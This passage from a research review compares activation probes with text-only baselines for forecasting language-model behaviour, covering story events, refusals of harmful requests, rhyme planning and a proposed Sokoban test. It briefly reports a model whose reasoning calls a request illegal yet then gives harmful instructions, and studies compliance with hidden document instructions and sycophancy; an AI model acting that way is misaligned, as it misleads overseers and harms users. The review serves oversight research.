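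| Length of the story so far | 0.541 | 0.520 | 0.590 | 0.513 |
| Label frequency | 0.472 | 0.430 | 0.473 | 0.466 |

The activations beat the better of the two main text predictors by 0.041 for Qwen, 0.081 for Gemma and Mistral, and 0.090 for OLMo. But those text predictors achieve between 57% and 81% of the activations' gain over label frequency. For three of the models, an embedding of the last three sentences does better than either of those predictors, which narrows the activations' lead to between 0.034 and 0.081. In Gemma's stories, the story's length so far provides about 40% of the gain by itself, presumably because certain kinds of events tend to occur at certain points in those stories.

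A stronger text reader might erase the probes' lead, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested one. They used a general-purpose embedding model that wasn't trained on these models' writing habits. The probes also had the advantage of using the best of 40 to 64 layers. Because the models compute their activations from text, the lead is a gain in usable information relative to these particular text predictors.

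### Fair tests at many horizons

To find out whether a lead could be luck, Jung and colleagues used a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 stories at random from the 100 test stories, allowing repeats.
2. Score both forecasters on that same draw and record the difference.
3. Repeat 10,000 times and see how much the difference varies.

Drawing whole stories matters because events in the same story are related, and treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. Some stories are harder for every forecaster, but scoring both forecasters on the same draw largely cancels that difficulty out of the difference between their scores.

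The study compared activations with two text predictors for each of 60 combinations of model and horizon, making 120 comparisons. Even if activations and text were equally good everywhere, about six of these would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. The researchers therefore applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 120, the next smallest by 119, and so on. They counted a lead only if the activations significantly beat both text predictors after this correction.

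The activations passed at one event ahead in all four models and at no longer horizon. This table shows their lead over the better text predictor:

| Events ahead | OLMo | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.090 | +0.041 | +0.081 | +0.081 |
| 2 | +0.027 | +0.016 | +0.012 | +0.008 |
| 3 | +0.027 | +0.008 | −0.014 | −0.014 |
| 4 | +0.026 | −0.017 | −0.022 | −0.019 |
| 5 | +0.006 | −0.002 | −0.020 | −0.057 |

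The probes beat label frequency for at least four events ahead in every model, and for nine in Gemma. That comparison alone would suggest that Gemma plans nine events ahead, but the evidence that the probes beat the text predictors is good only for the next event.

The activations' lead over readers of the same text shrinks for more distant events, partly because those events are harder to predict with either method. The lead also shrinks as a share of the activations' gain over label frequency. In OLMo, that share falls from 39% at one event ahead to 19% at two, and in Mistral it falls from 43% to 7%.

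Hidden states may still have a small advantage at two events ahead. All four results at that distance favour them, and 100 stories per model may be too few to confirm differences of 0.01 or 0.02. The study also used baselined probing, which can miss a gain that conditional probing would detect.

The number of bootstrap draws can also limit what a test can detect. With 10,000 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10,001. Multiplying that by 120 gives 0.012, the value reported for all eight next-event comparisons. Jung and colleagues also split the forecasts by how far the story had progressed, which required 1,300 comparisons. The smallest possible corrected value was then 0.13, so no lead could have counted as significant, however large. They note this and treat those results as descriptive.

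### Steering the more readable model fails

For the causal test, the researchers tried to change how many social events a story contains. They took the next-event probe's direction for social events in activation space and added it to or subtracted it from one layer's activations at every token of the story. They set the strength in multiples of how much activations normally vary along that direction.

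In OLMo, this worked at high strengths. At 16 times the normal variation, adding the direction raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. A random direction of the same size lowered it by 7. Doubling the strength increased the effects but damaged some of the text. Of the 100 stories steered towards social events, 7 contained no events.

In Gemma, no strength worked in both directions. At 8 times the normal variation, adding and subtracting the direction both reduced social events, and most of the stories degenerated. At higher strengths, all the stories degenerated. Yet Gemma's future events were easier to decode than OLMo's, both overall and for social events relative to their frequency. A different layer or kind of edit might have worked better, so the failure doesn't prove that Gemma doesn't use the information.

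The OLMo experiment shows that the direction can change what the model writes, but not that the activations at the end of one event normally determine the next. The edit applied throughout the story, so once it had made the early events more social, the text itself would have made later social events more likely. The edit also reduced the shares of internal and world-state events.

### The next paragraph and the end of a calculation

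In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode a whole paragraph, which is more ambitious than decoding an event's label. They recorded a small Llama model's activations at the break between two paragraphs and tried to recover the next paragraph in two ways. The first method transfers the activations to a copy of the model that has no other text to work from, and the copy then generates text. The second trains a linear map from the activations to an encoding that a separate program turns into text.

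They measured how similar each result was to the paragraph the model actually wrote:

| Source of the predicted paragraph | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Copy of the model with no context | 0.20 |
| Copy with the transferred activations | 0.43 |
| Copy shown the first five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Trained linear map | 0.55 |
| Model run again on the full preceding text | 0.82 |

Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the activations contain about as much information as five tokens of the coming paragraph. But none of the weaker baselines had read the preceding paragraphs, which usually make the topic clear, so any advantage the activations have over an ordinary reader of the same text remains unmeasured. The simulation baseline in the last row predicts far better than either decoder.

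The decoders also recovered the topic much better than the details. The linear map got at least the general domain right in 76% of cases but matched details backed by some supporting facts in only 3%. Running the model again achieved 99% and 79% on the same two measures.

Reasoning has a clearer end point than a story. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probed models for their final answer at every step of their written reasoning. In one task, the model has to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence, and it counts through the sequence in writing. In a model trained for the task, a probe for the final answer did no better than guessing until the model had counted the last digit:

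| Point in the reasoning | 3 digits left | 2 digits left | 1 digit left | Last digit just counted | Highest value after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the final answer | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A forecaster who reads the prompt could count the digits and know the correct answer before the model writes anything. If the model counts correctly, reading the text would give a much earlier forecast than the probe does in this task.

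Xu and colleagues compared the probes with random guessing and with the model's answers when it had to respond without reasoning. On easier questions, such as those testing common sense, probes at the start of the reasoning beat guessing. But on almost all tasks, these probes gave the right answer less often than the model did when it answered immediately. Asking the model for an immediate answer requires no access to its activations, so it is a sensible baseline for early forecasts.

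The same study shows how a text shortcut can look like a plan. Early activations predicted the total length of the reasoning well in the counting task, where a longer sequence takes longer to count. They predicted it much less well in a task that asks whether two points in a network are connected, where the length depends on a path the model hasn't traced yet. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) also found that the planning horizon depends on the task, using the mutual information between compressed hidden states instead of a probe's accuracy.

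### Will the model comply?

An overseer may care more about whether a model's final response will be harmful than about its next paragraph. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) compares ways to predict from open-weight reasoning models' finished reasoning whether they will refuse harmful requests. The reasoning can mislead a reader. In one example, the model writes in its reasoning that the task is illegal and that it shouldn't answer, but then provides harmful instructions.

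The linear probe uses the activations at the end of the reasoning. The text readers it is compared with include the language model GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller text classifier trained on the same task, and the harmfulness classifiers supplied with the benchmarks. The table compares the probe with the best text reader on each measure. The ranking score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision.

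| Model and benchmark | F1, probe | F1, best text reader | Ranking, probe | Ranking, best text reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, StrongReject | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-7B, SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 52.0 | 78.8 | 58.2 |
| s1.1-7B, HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 | 82.9 | 73.3 |
| s1.1-14B, StrongReject | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B, StrongReject | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, StrongReject | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
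| R1-Llama-8B, StrongReject | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The probe has a higher F1 score in every row, by 6 to 19 points. Its ranking score is clearly higher in four rows, tied in two, and 7 points lower in the last. F1 depends on the cut-off between "safe" and "unsafe", while the ranking score doesn't. The researchers fitted the probe to this task, but the harmfulness classifiers still use a rule designed to detect harmful text, not to predict refusals. Some of the probe's lead on F1 may therefore come from a better cut-off rather than better information.

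The text readers were also fairly weak. GPT-4.1-nano received instructions but no training examples in these tests. In a smaller test of 60 cases, the larger GPT-4.1 received 100 examples and still did worse than the probe, as did seven graduate students. Today's language models would be stronger readers, especially after training on thousands of examples. Compared with them, access to the original activations may add only a little, as Oldfield and colleagues found with more closely matched monitors.

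Chan and colleagues also made forecasts from unfinished reasoning. The probe's F1 was about 50 before the reasoning began and rose steadily to between 75 and 80 by its end. After 30 to 40 sentences of reasoning, probes predicted the response 50 sentences later with an F1 of 50 to 60. These results compare probes only with one another. A text reader given only the request might match the earliest forecasts, because models refuse some kinds of requests more often than others.

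### Estimating the odds after every sentence

A reasoning model may comply with a request on one attempt and refuse on the next. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to predict the probability of a behaviour instead of a single outcome. They stopped four models after each sentence of a response, had them finish it at least ten times from that point, and recorded how often the behaviour occurred. They then trained linear probes to predict this frequency from the activations at the end of each sentence.

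The six behaviours included complying with harmful requests, following instructions hidden in a document, and siding with a user who is in the wrong. The probes identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and behaviour. The study compared the probes with a random forecast and one that always predicts the average probability. Neither forecast uses the text, so the study doesn't show how much the activations improve on predictions from the text alone.

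The repeated completions are a simulation baseline and also supply the correct answers for the test, so a probe can't beat them here. But generating them took between 4 and 40 hours on one to four graphics processors for each model and behaviour, while training a probe took seconds to minutes on an ordinary processor.

One example suggests where activations might help. Two responses to the same harmful request began almost identically, with "Okay, so I need to" and "Alright, so I need to". After the first sentence, the chance that the model would comply was 70% in one case and 40% in the other. Few readers would see anything in the wording to explain that gap. Many such pairs would provide good counterfactual test positions.

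How well a probe forecasts also depends on its training data. Kortukov and colleagues trained a second set of probes only on final answers, where the behaviour is already visible in the text. From the early reasoning, these forecast much worse than the first set, though the gap narrowed as the answer approached. A probe that can detect compliance in an answer may therefore be poor at predicting it beforehand.

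The researchers then used their forecasts to control the models without editing any activations. The model wrote ten versions of its next sentence, a probe scored each one, and the method kept the version that made the desired behaviour most likely. One model originally preferred a smaller immediate reward 46% of the time, and the method lowered this to 5% or raised it to 89%, depending on the aim. This is strong evidence that the forecasts are useful. But it doesn't show that the model relies on the activations the probe reads, because the method changes behaviour by choosing text, and a text-based forecaster could choose sentences in the same way.

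### Another model as the text reader

In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) made their forecasts even earlier, after the model had read the prompt but before it had written anything. They trained networks on up to 500,000 prompts to predict the average activations of the answer. They then applied a probe trained on real answers to the predicted activations to estimate whether the answer would show an unwanted behaviour, such as deception.

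The baseline predicted the behaviour directly from the prompt's activations. A method that first forecast the answer's activations did better in all four groups of behaviours, although some gains were small. Both methods use activations, so the comparison shows which way of reading them works better, but not whether either predicts behaviour better than the text does.

A different experiment in the same paper comes closer to a text baseline. He and Jiralerspong replaced the activations of the model they wanted to forecast with those of Qwen2.5, an older model that had read the same prompts. Qwen2.5 has no access to the other model's internal state, so in this role it is simply a capable reader of the text. The scores are shares of explained variance:

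| Answer activations to predict | From the model's own activations | From Qwen2.5's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The older model achieves at least 94% of the score in both cases, so most of what can be learned from the activations about the coming answer is also available to another model that reads the prompt. The result concerns the answer's average activations, which probably depend heavily on its topic. The share could be lower for rare behaviours.

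The same swap would give the story experiment the stronger text reader it lacks. Researchers could run Gemma's stories through Qwen, train a probe on Qwen's activations, and measure how much of Gemma's 0.081 lead remains.

### Changing a rhyme before the model writes it

Rhymes allow a more precise causal test than steering a whole story, because the planned word comes at the end of a line and the earlier words must lead to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model normally ended the next line with "rabbit". Internal features for that word were active before the line began. When the experimenters suppressed them, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

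Nainani and colleagues turned this into a general test. A feature counts as planning only if it represents a later word and suppressing it early both removes that word and changes the words leading up to it. Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, completed the same couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature passed the test. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. On programming tasks, the same model planned some words but not others.

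Hanna and Ameisen (2026), cited by Kortukov and colleagues, require a similar effect on both the future word and the words that prepare for it, and found that this kind of planning increases with model size. According to Jung and colleagues, Ma and Rui (2026) found that the effect of editing a future rhyme depends on the model and on where in the text the edit is made.

These tests are good evidence that some models use a decoded word to shape the line before it. They don't test whether decoding predicts that word better than reading the text does, and in Claude's couplet decoding may add little. A reader who sees "carrot" and "grab it" could easily guess "rabbit".

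## A complete test, designed for one Sokoban agent

The published studies contain most of the parts of a fair comparison, but none of the Sokoban studies combines them all. The combination below is this report's own, and its numbers are illustrative unless attributed to a named study. The agent is a trained DRC(3,3) that always takes its most probable action.

### Fix the label and the horizons

The label is the box and direction of the first push the agent makes at least *h* steps from now. Four boxes and four directions give 16 possible labels, and a 17th covers the case where no push follows. Predicting pushes is more useful to an overseer than predicting single steps, because one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The test uses horizons of *h* = 1, 5, 10 and 20, with 10 as the main horizon. A horizon of 50 would be too long, because many episodes would end before then.

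A poor choice of label can undermine the rest of a probing study. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave several AI research systems a trained Sokoban agent and the question that Bush and colleagues had studied, but not their results. The best system recovered 76% of the original findings on average, and the others recovered between 6% and 19%. Judging from their records, the weaker systems seem to have chosen unsuitable things to probe for early on and so hampered their later work on planning and edits.

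The researchers should therefore try out labels on a few hundred levels, discard those levels, and then write down their chosen label, the horizons and the main comparison before they train anything. Otherwise they could test several labels at four horizons and report whichever result favoured the plan.

### Train one predictor on different inputs

The baseline receives every board since the level began, every past move, and the move the agent has just chosen. The DRC's memory at the end of a step already contains the chosen move, so withholding it from the baseline would give the activations an advantage that has nothing to do with planning.

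The predictor can follow the design of Chung and colleagues, in which a convolutional encoder processes each board and a three-layer Transformer combines the results. The researchers train it separately on four inputs:

- **History:** the boards and moves only.
- **History and arrows:** the same, plus the box and agent directions that linear probes decode for each square.
- **History and memory:** the boards and moves, plus the DRC's main memory, which is 3 × 64 × 32 = 6,144 numbers.
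- **History and untrained memory:** the boards and moves, plus the memory of a DRC with random weights that has received the same boards.

Adding the arrows tests the decoded plan itself. Adding the whole memory is conditional probing, and a gain from it could come from anything the network has computed. If the arrows alone produce most of that gain, the plan is a likely source. The untrained DRC has also processed the history, so if its memory helps as much as the trained agent's, training isn't responsible for the gain.

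The probes that decode the arrows need to be trained on different levels from the predictor. Otherwise, the arrows would be more accurate in the predictor's training data than on new levels, and the predictor would learn to rely on them too much.

Taufeeque and colleagues used a standard set of 50,000 medium-difficulty levels that their agent had never trained on. The test could use 30,000 of these for the predictors, 5,000 for the probes, 5,000 for tuning and 10,000 for the final evaluation. If episodes average 40 steps, the predictors would get 1.2 million positions, 24 times as many as in Chung and colleagues' largest training set. Training the predictors on smaller portions as well would show whether the baseline is still catching up as the data grows.

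One network may also have quirks that another lacks, so a sensible minimum is three agents of each type and three predictors for each agent, as in Chung and colleagues' study.

### Add a simulated run

A copy of the DRC with the same memory, playing in an exact simulator, will predict every push correctly. Running it on a sample of positions is still a useful check, because any mismatch means a mistake in the recordings or the software.

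Starting the copy on the current board with a blank memory makes a more informative baseline. Someone who can query the agent but can't read or set its memory could do this. The errors would show how much the agent's next pushes depend on what happened earlier. A run in a learned world model would show what happens without an exact simulator. Such runs worked very well for Chung and colleagues while the model was accurate.

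Another baseline is to assume that the agent plays perfectly and predict that it will follow a shortest solution to the level, found with A\*, a standard search algorithm. Taufeeque and colleagues report that A\* takes between a few seconds and 15 minutes to solve a level on one processor.

| Forecaster | Access it needs | Preparation | Cost of one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest solution | Current board | Almost none | Seconds to 15 minutes |
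| Predictor with history | Boards and moves | Recorded episodes, training | One run of the predictor |
| Predictor with arrows or memory | Boards, moves and activations | The same, plus recorded activations, and probes for the arrows | One run of the predictor (the agent computes the activations anyway) |
| Simulated run | The agent and a simulator, ideally also its memory | A simulator or a trained world model | At least *h* runs of the agent |

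The DRC has only 1.29 million parameters, so even 20 extra runs take very little computation. Saving computation is therefore a weak reason to prefer the plan over a simulation in Sokoban.

### Split by level and score each horizon

Each level, together with any rotated or reflected versions of it, belongs entirely to one part of the data. Neighbouring positions in an episode have the same walls, almost the same box locations and often the same next push. If one is in the training data and another is in the test data, a large predictor can do well by recognising the level. Taufeeque and colleagues tuned their probes on 20% of the time steps rather than 20% of the levels, but this is a smaller problem for a linear probe, which can't memorise much, than for a Transformer.

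At each horizon, the researchers report every forecaster's accuracy and log loss. They also report how much these scores differ between each forecaster that uses activations as well as history and the one that uses history alone. A random sample of test positions gives the result for normal play. Two special sets of positions help show where a difference comes from.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two levels that differ in one wall or box, chosen so that the best route changes. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) describes a precedent from language research called *contrast sets*, in which experts make small changes to a test item so that the correct answer changes.

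A program can generate the pairs by taking a level from the test data, adding or removing one wall, and solving both versions with A\*. It keeps a pair if the best route in one version is blocked or needlessly long in the other. The agent then plays each version from the start, with no memory of the other.

A forecaster gets credit only if it is right about both versions in a pair. If the agent changes its push in every pair, a forecaster that ignores the extra wall and gives the same answer twice can be right on up to 50% of the positions, but on 0% of the pairs. A forecaster therefore can't score well by relying on general habits, such as expecting boxes to go to the nearest target.

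The agent will sometimes fail to respond to the new wall, and those pairs should stay in the test. A forecaster that assumes sensible play will get them wrong, while a good plan reader should reveal that the agent has missed the change.

Levels with two equally short routes are less useful than they seem, because the agent may still consistently prefer one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* traces how the DRC breaks such ties. The connections that select between directions are stronger for down than for right, and the network extends a path straight ahead more readily than around a corner. A baseline could learn both tendencies from enough recorded games.

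### Disagreement sets

A disagreement set contains the test positions where two forecasters predict different pushes. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) used the same principle to compare neural networks as models of human vision. Two accurate networks give the same answer for most ordinary images, so those images do little to show which is the better model. When the networks disagree, a person's answer is evidence against at least one of them.

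Golan and colleagues generated most of their images artificially, and many looked like meaningless noise to people. Sokoban researchers can search recorded games instead, so the test uses only positions the agent reaches.

Suppose the baseline and the plan forecast (the predictor with arrows) compare like this:

| | Share of positions | Baseline right | Plan forecast right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 85% | 98% | 98% |
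| They disagree | 15% | 30% | 70% |
| All positions | 100% | 87.8% | 93.8% |

The totals are weighted averages:

baseline: 0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.878

plan forecast: 0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.938

The two forecasts conflict in only 15% of positions, so a 40-point difference in those positions becomes a 6-point difference overall. An overseer deciding whether to install a plan reader needs the overall difference. Once the overseer has both forecasts, the 40-point difference is the relevant one whenever they conflict.

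### Why the baseline's mistakes make an unfair test

Comparing the two forecasts only on positions that the baseline gets wrong would favour the plan forecast, because the baseline scores 0% on that set by definition. In the example, the baseline is wrong in 12.2% of all positions, and in 10.5% of all positions the baseline is wrong and the plan forecast is right. The plan forecast would therefore score 86% on that set.

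But one could just as easily select only the positions that the plan forecast gets wrong. These make up 6.2% of all positions, and the ones among them that the baseline gets right make up 4.5%. On this set, the baseline would score 73% and the plan forecast 0%, even though neither forecaster has changed.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found this bias in practice in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 language models to remove the easy items from a test, then ranked all the models on the remaining items. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none rose. The filter for the chess puzzles creates the same problem for anyone using the small network as a baseline.

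Selecting the cases where the two forecasters disagree avoids this bias, because the selection treats both forecasters alike and doesn't depend on the agent's next push. Researchers can list the cases before they look at that push. If the forecasters are equally accurate overall, they will also be equally accurate on these cases. But the set is fair only for comparing those two forecasters, so testing a stronger baseline requires a new set.

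### How many levels the test needs

Suppose the random sample has 1,000 positions, each from a different level. The lead of 6 points has a standard error of 1.2 points, which gives a 95% interval from 3.6 to 8.4. This calculation follows *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which recommends pairing the two scores by subtracting them on each test item before averaging, as does *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025). Pairing requires no extra data, but in this example it reduces the standard error only slightly, from 1.3 points, because the two forecasters are rarely wrong on the same position.

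The 1,000 positions might come from only 100 levels, ten from each. In the worst case, the gap between the two forecasters is the same at all ten positions in a level, so the test has only 100 independent results. The standard error then rises to 3.8 points, and the interval runs from −1.5 to 13.5, so the lead could be luck. Miller gives a formula that corrects for such groups. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the correction tripled the standard error.

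*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an alternative, a mixed model that can compare several forecasters at once. Its simple form assumes that any two items in a group are equally related. But Sokoban positions one step apart are much more alike than the first and last positions of an episode, so Miller's formula is the safer choice here.

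The researchers should also calculate the sample size in advance. With one position per level, about 47 disagreements would give an 80% chance of detecting a 70-to-30 split at the usual 5% threshold. If 15% of positions are disagreements, that requires roughly 310 levels. Detecting a 55-to-45 split would require about 780 disagreements, or 5,200 levels, so the 10,000 test levels would be enough.

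### Edit the plan in separate episodes

None of these scores measures whether the agent uses its plan. To test this, the researchers use levels with two workable routes, like Bush and colleagues' shortcut levels. They edit the agent's memory to contain the route it wouldn't normally take, then see which route it follows.

An edit leaves the board unchanged, so a forecaster that relies on observations can't predict the new route. The edited episodes must therefore stay out of the predictive scores.

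Edits are also harder to get right than probes. The best system in Du and Chung's study recovered the original probing results more often than the causal intervention results. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that the patterns in this network's channels are offset by a square or two from the matching places on the board, so an edit aimed at the visible square can miss.

A more general problem is that an edit can put the network into a state it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common editing methods often do this. Suppose two activations normally stay within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal states. Copying the second number of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the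 centre.

This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But Grant and colleagues also built examples in which the unusual state activates a normally inactive pathway, and the network still does what the experimenter expected. A DRC might likewise take the long route after an edit without using its plan in the normal way.

The software library *reward-lens* (2026) checks for unusual states by measuring how far an edited activation lies from the average of ordinary ones, allowing for how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. By default, it flags distances above 2, which is much too low for the 32 numbers that a DRC layer stores for each square. If those numbers are roughly normally distributed, an ordinary state will typically be √32 ≈ 5.7 from the average. A better limit is the distance within which 99% of unedited states fall, and the researchers should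 report separately how often edits within that limit succeed.

The matched pairs allow a less disruptive edit. If an added wall makes the agent take the long route, the researchers can copy the activations along that route into the version without the wall. The network produced the copied values itself, but combining them with the existing activations may still create an unusual state, so the distance check still applies. Copying activations from an unrelated level, and adding random changes of the same size, would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the memory.

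### Four possible results

| Predictive advantage | Causal effect | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent uses the plan, and reading it reveals pushes that the baseline misses. An overseer could use it for warnings and perhaps to change what the agent does. |
| Yes | No | The plan is useful for warnings. The agent may act on another copy of the information, or the edits may have failed, so there is no basis for preventing a push by rewriting the plan. |
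| No | Yes | The agent uses the plan, but an observer can predict its pushes equally well from the boards and moves. The plan may help to explain or steer the agent. |
| No | No | The decoded information may be left over from earlier processing, or the probes and edits may be too weak. There is no reason yet to rely on it for either purpose. |

A "no" in this table is weaker evidence than a "yes", because a better probe, a better edit or a larger sample could overturn it. In the DRC that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, for example, edits to the agent's own planned path worked much more often when researchers changed the agent-movement channels directly than when they used a probe.

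The same agent can also fall into different rows at different horizons. The next push may be predictable from the board alone, so that the plan has a causal effect but no predictive advantage. The same plan might have both for actions ten steps ahead.
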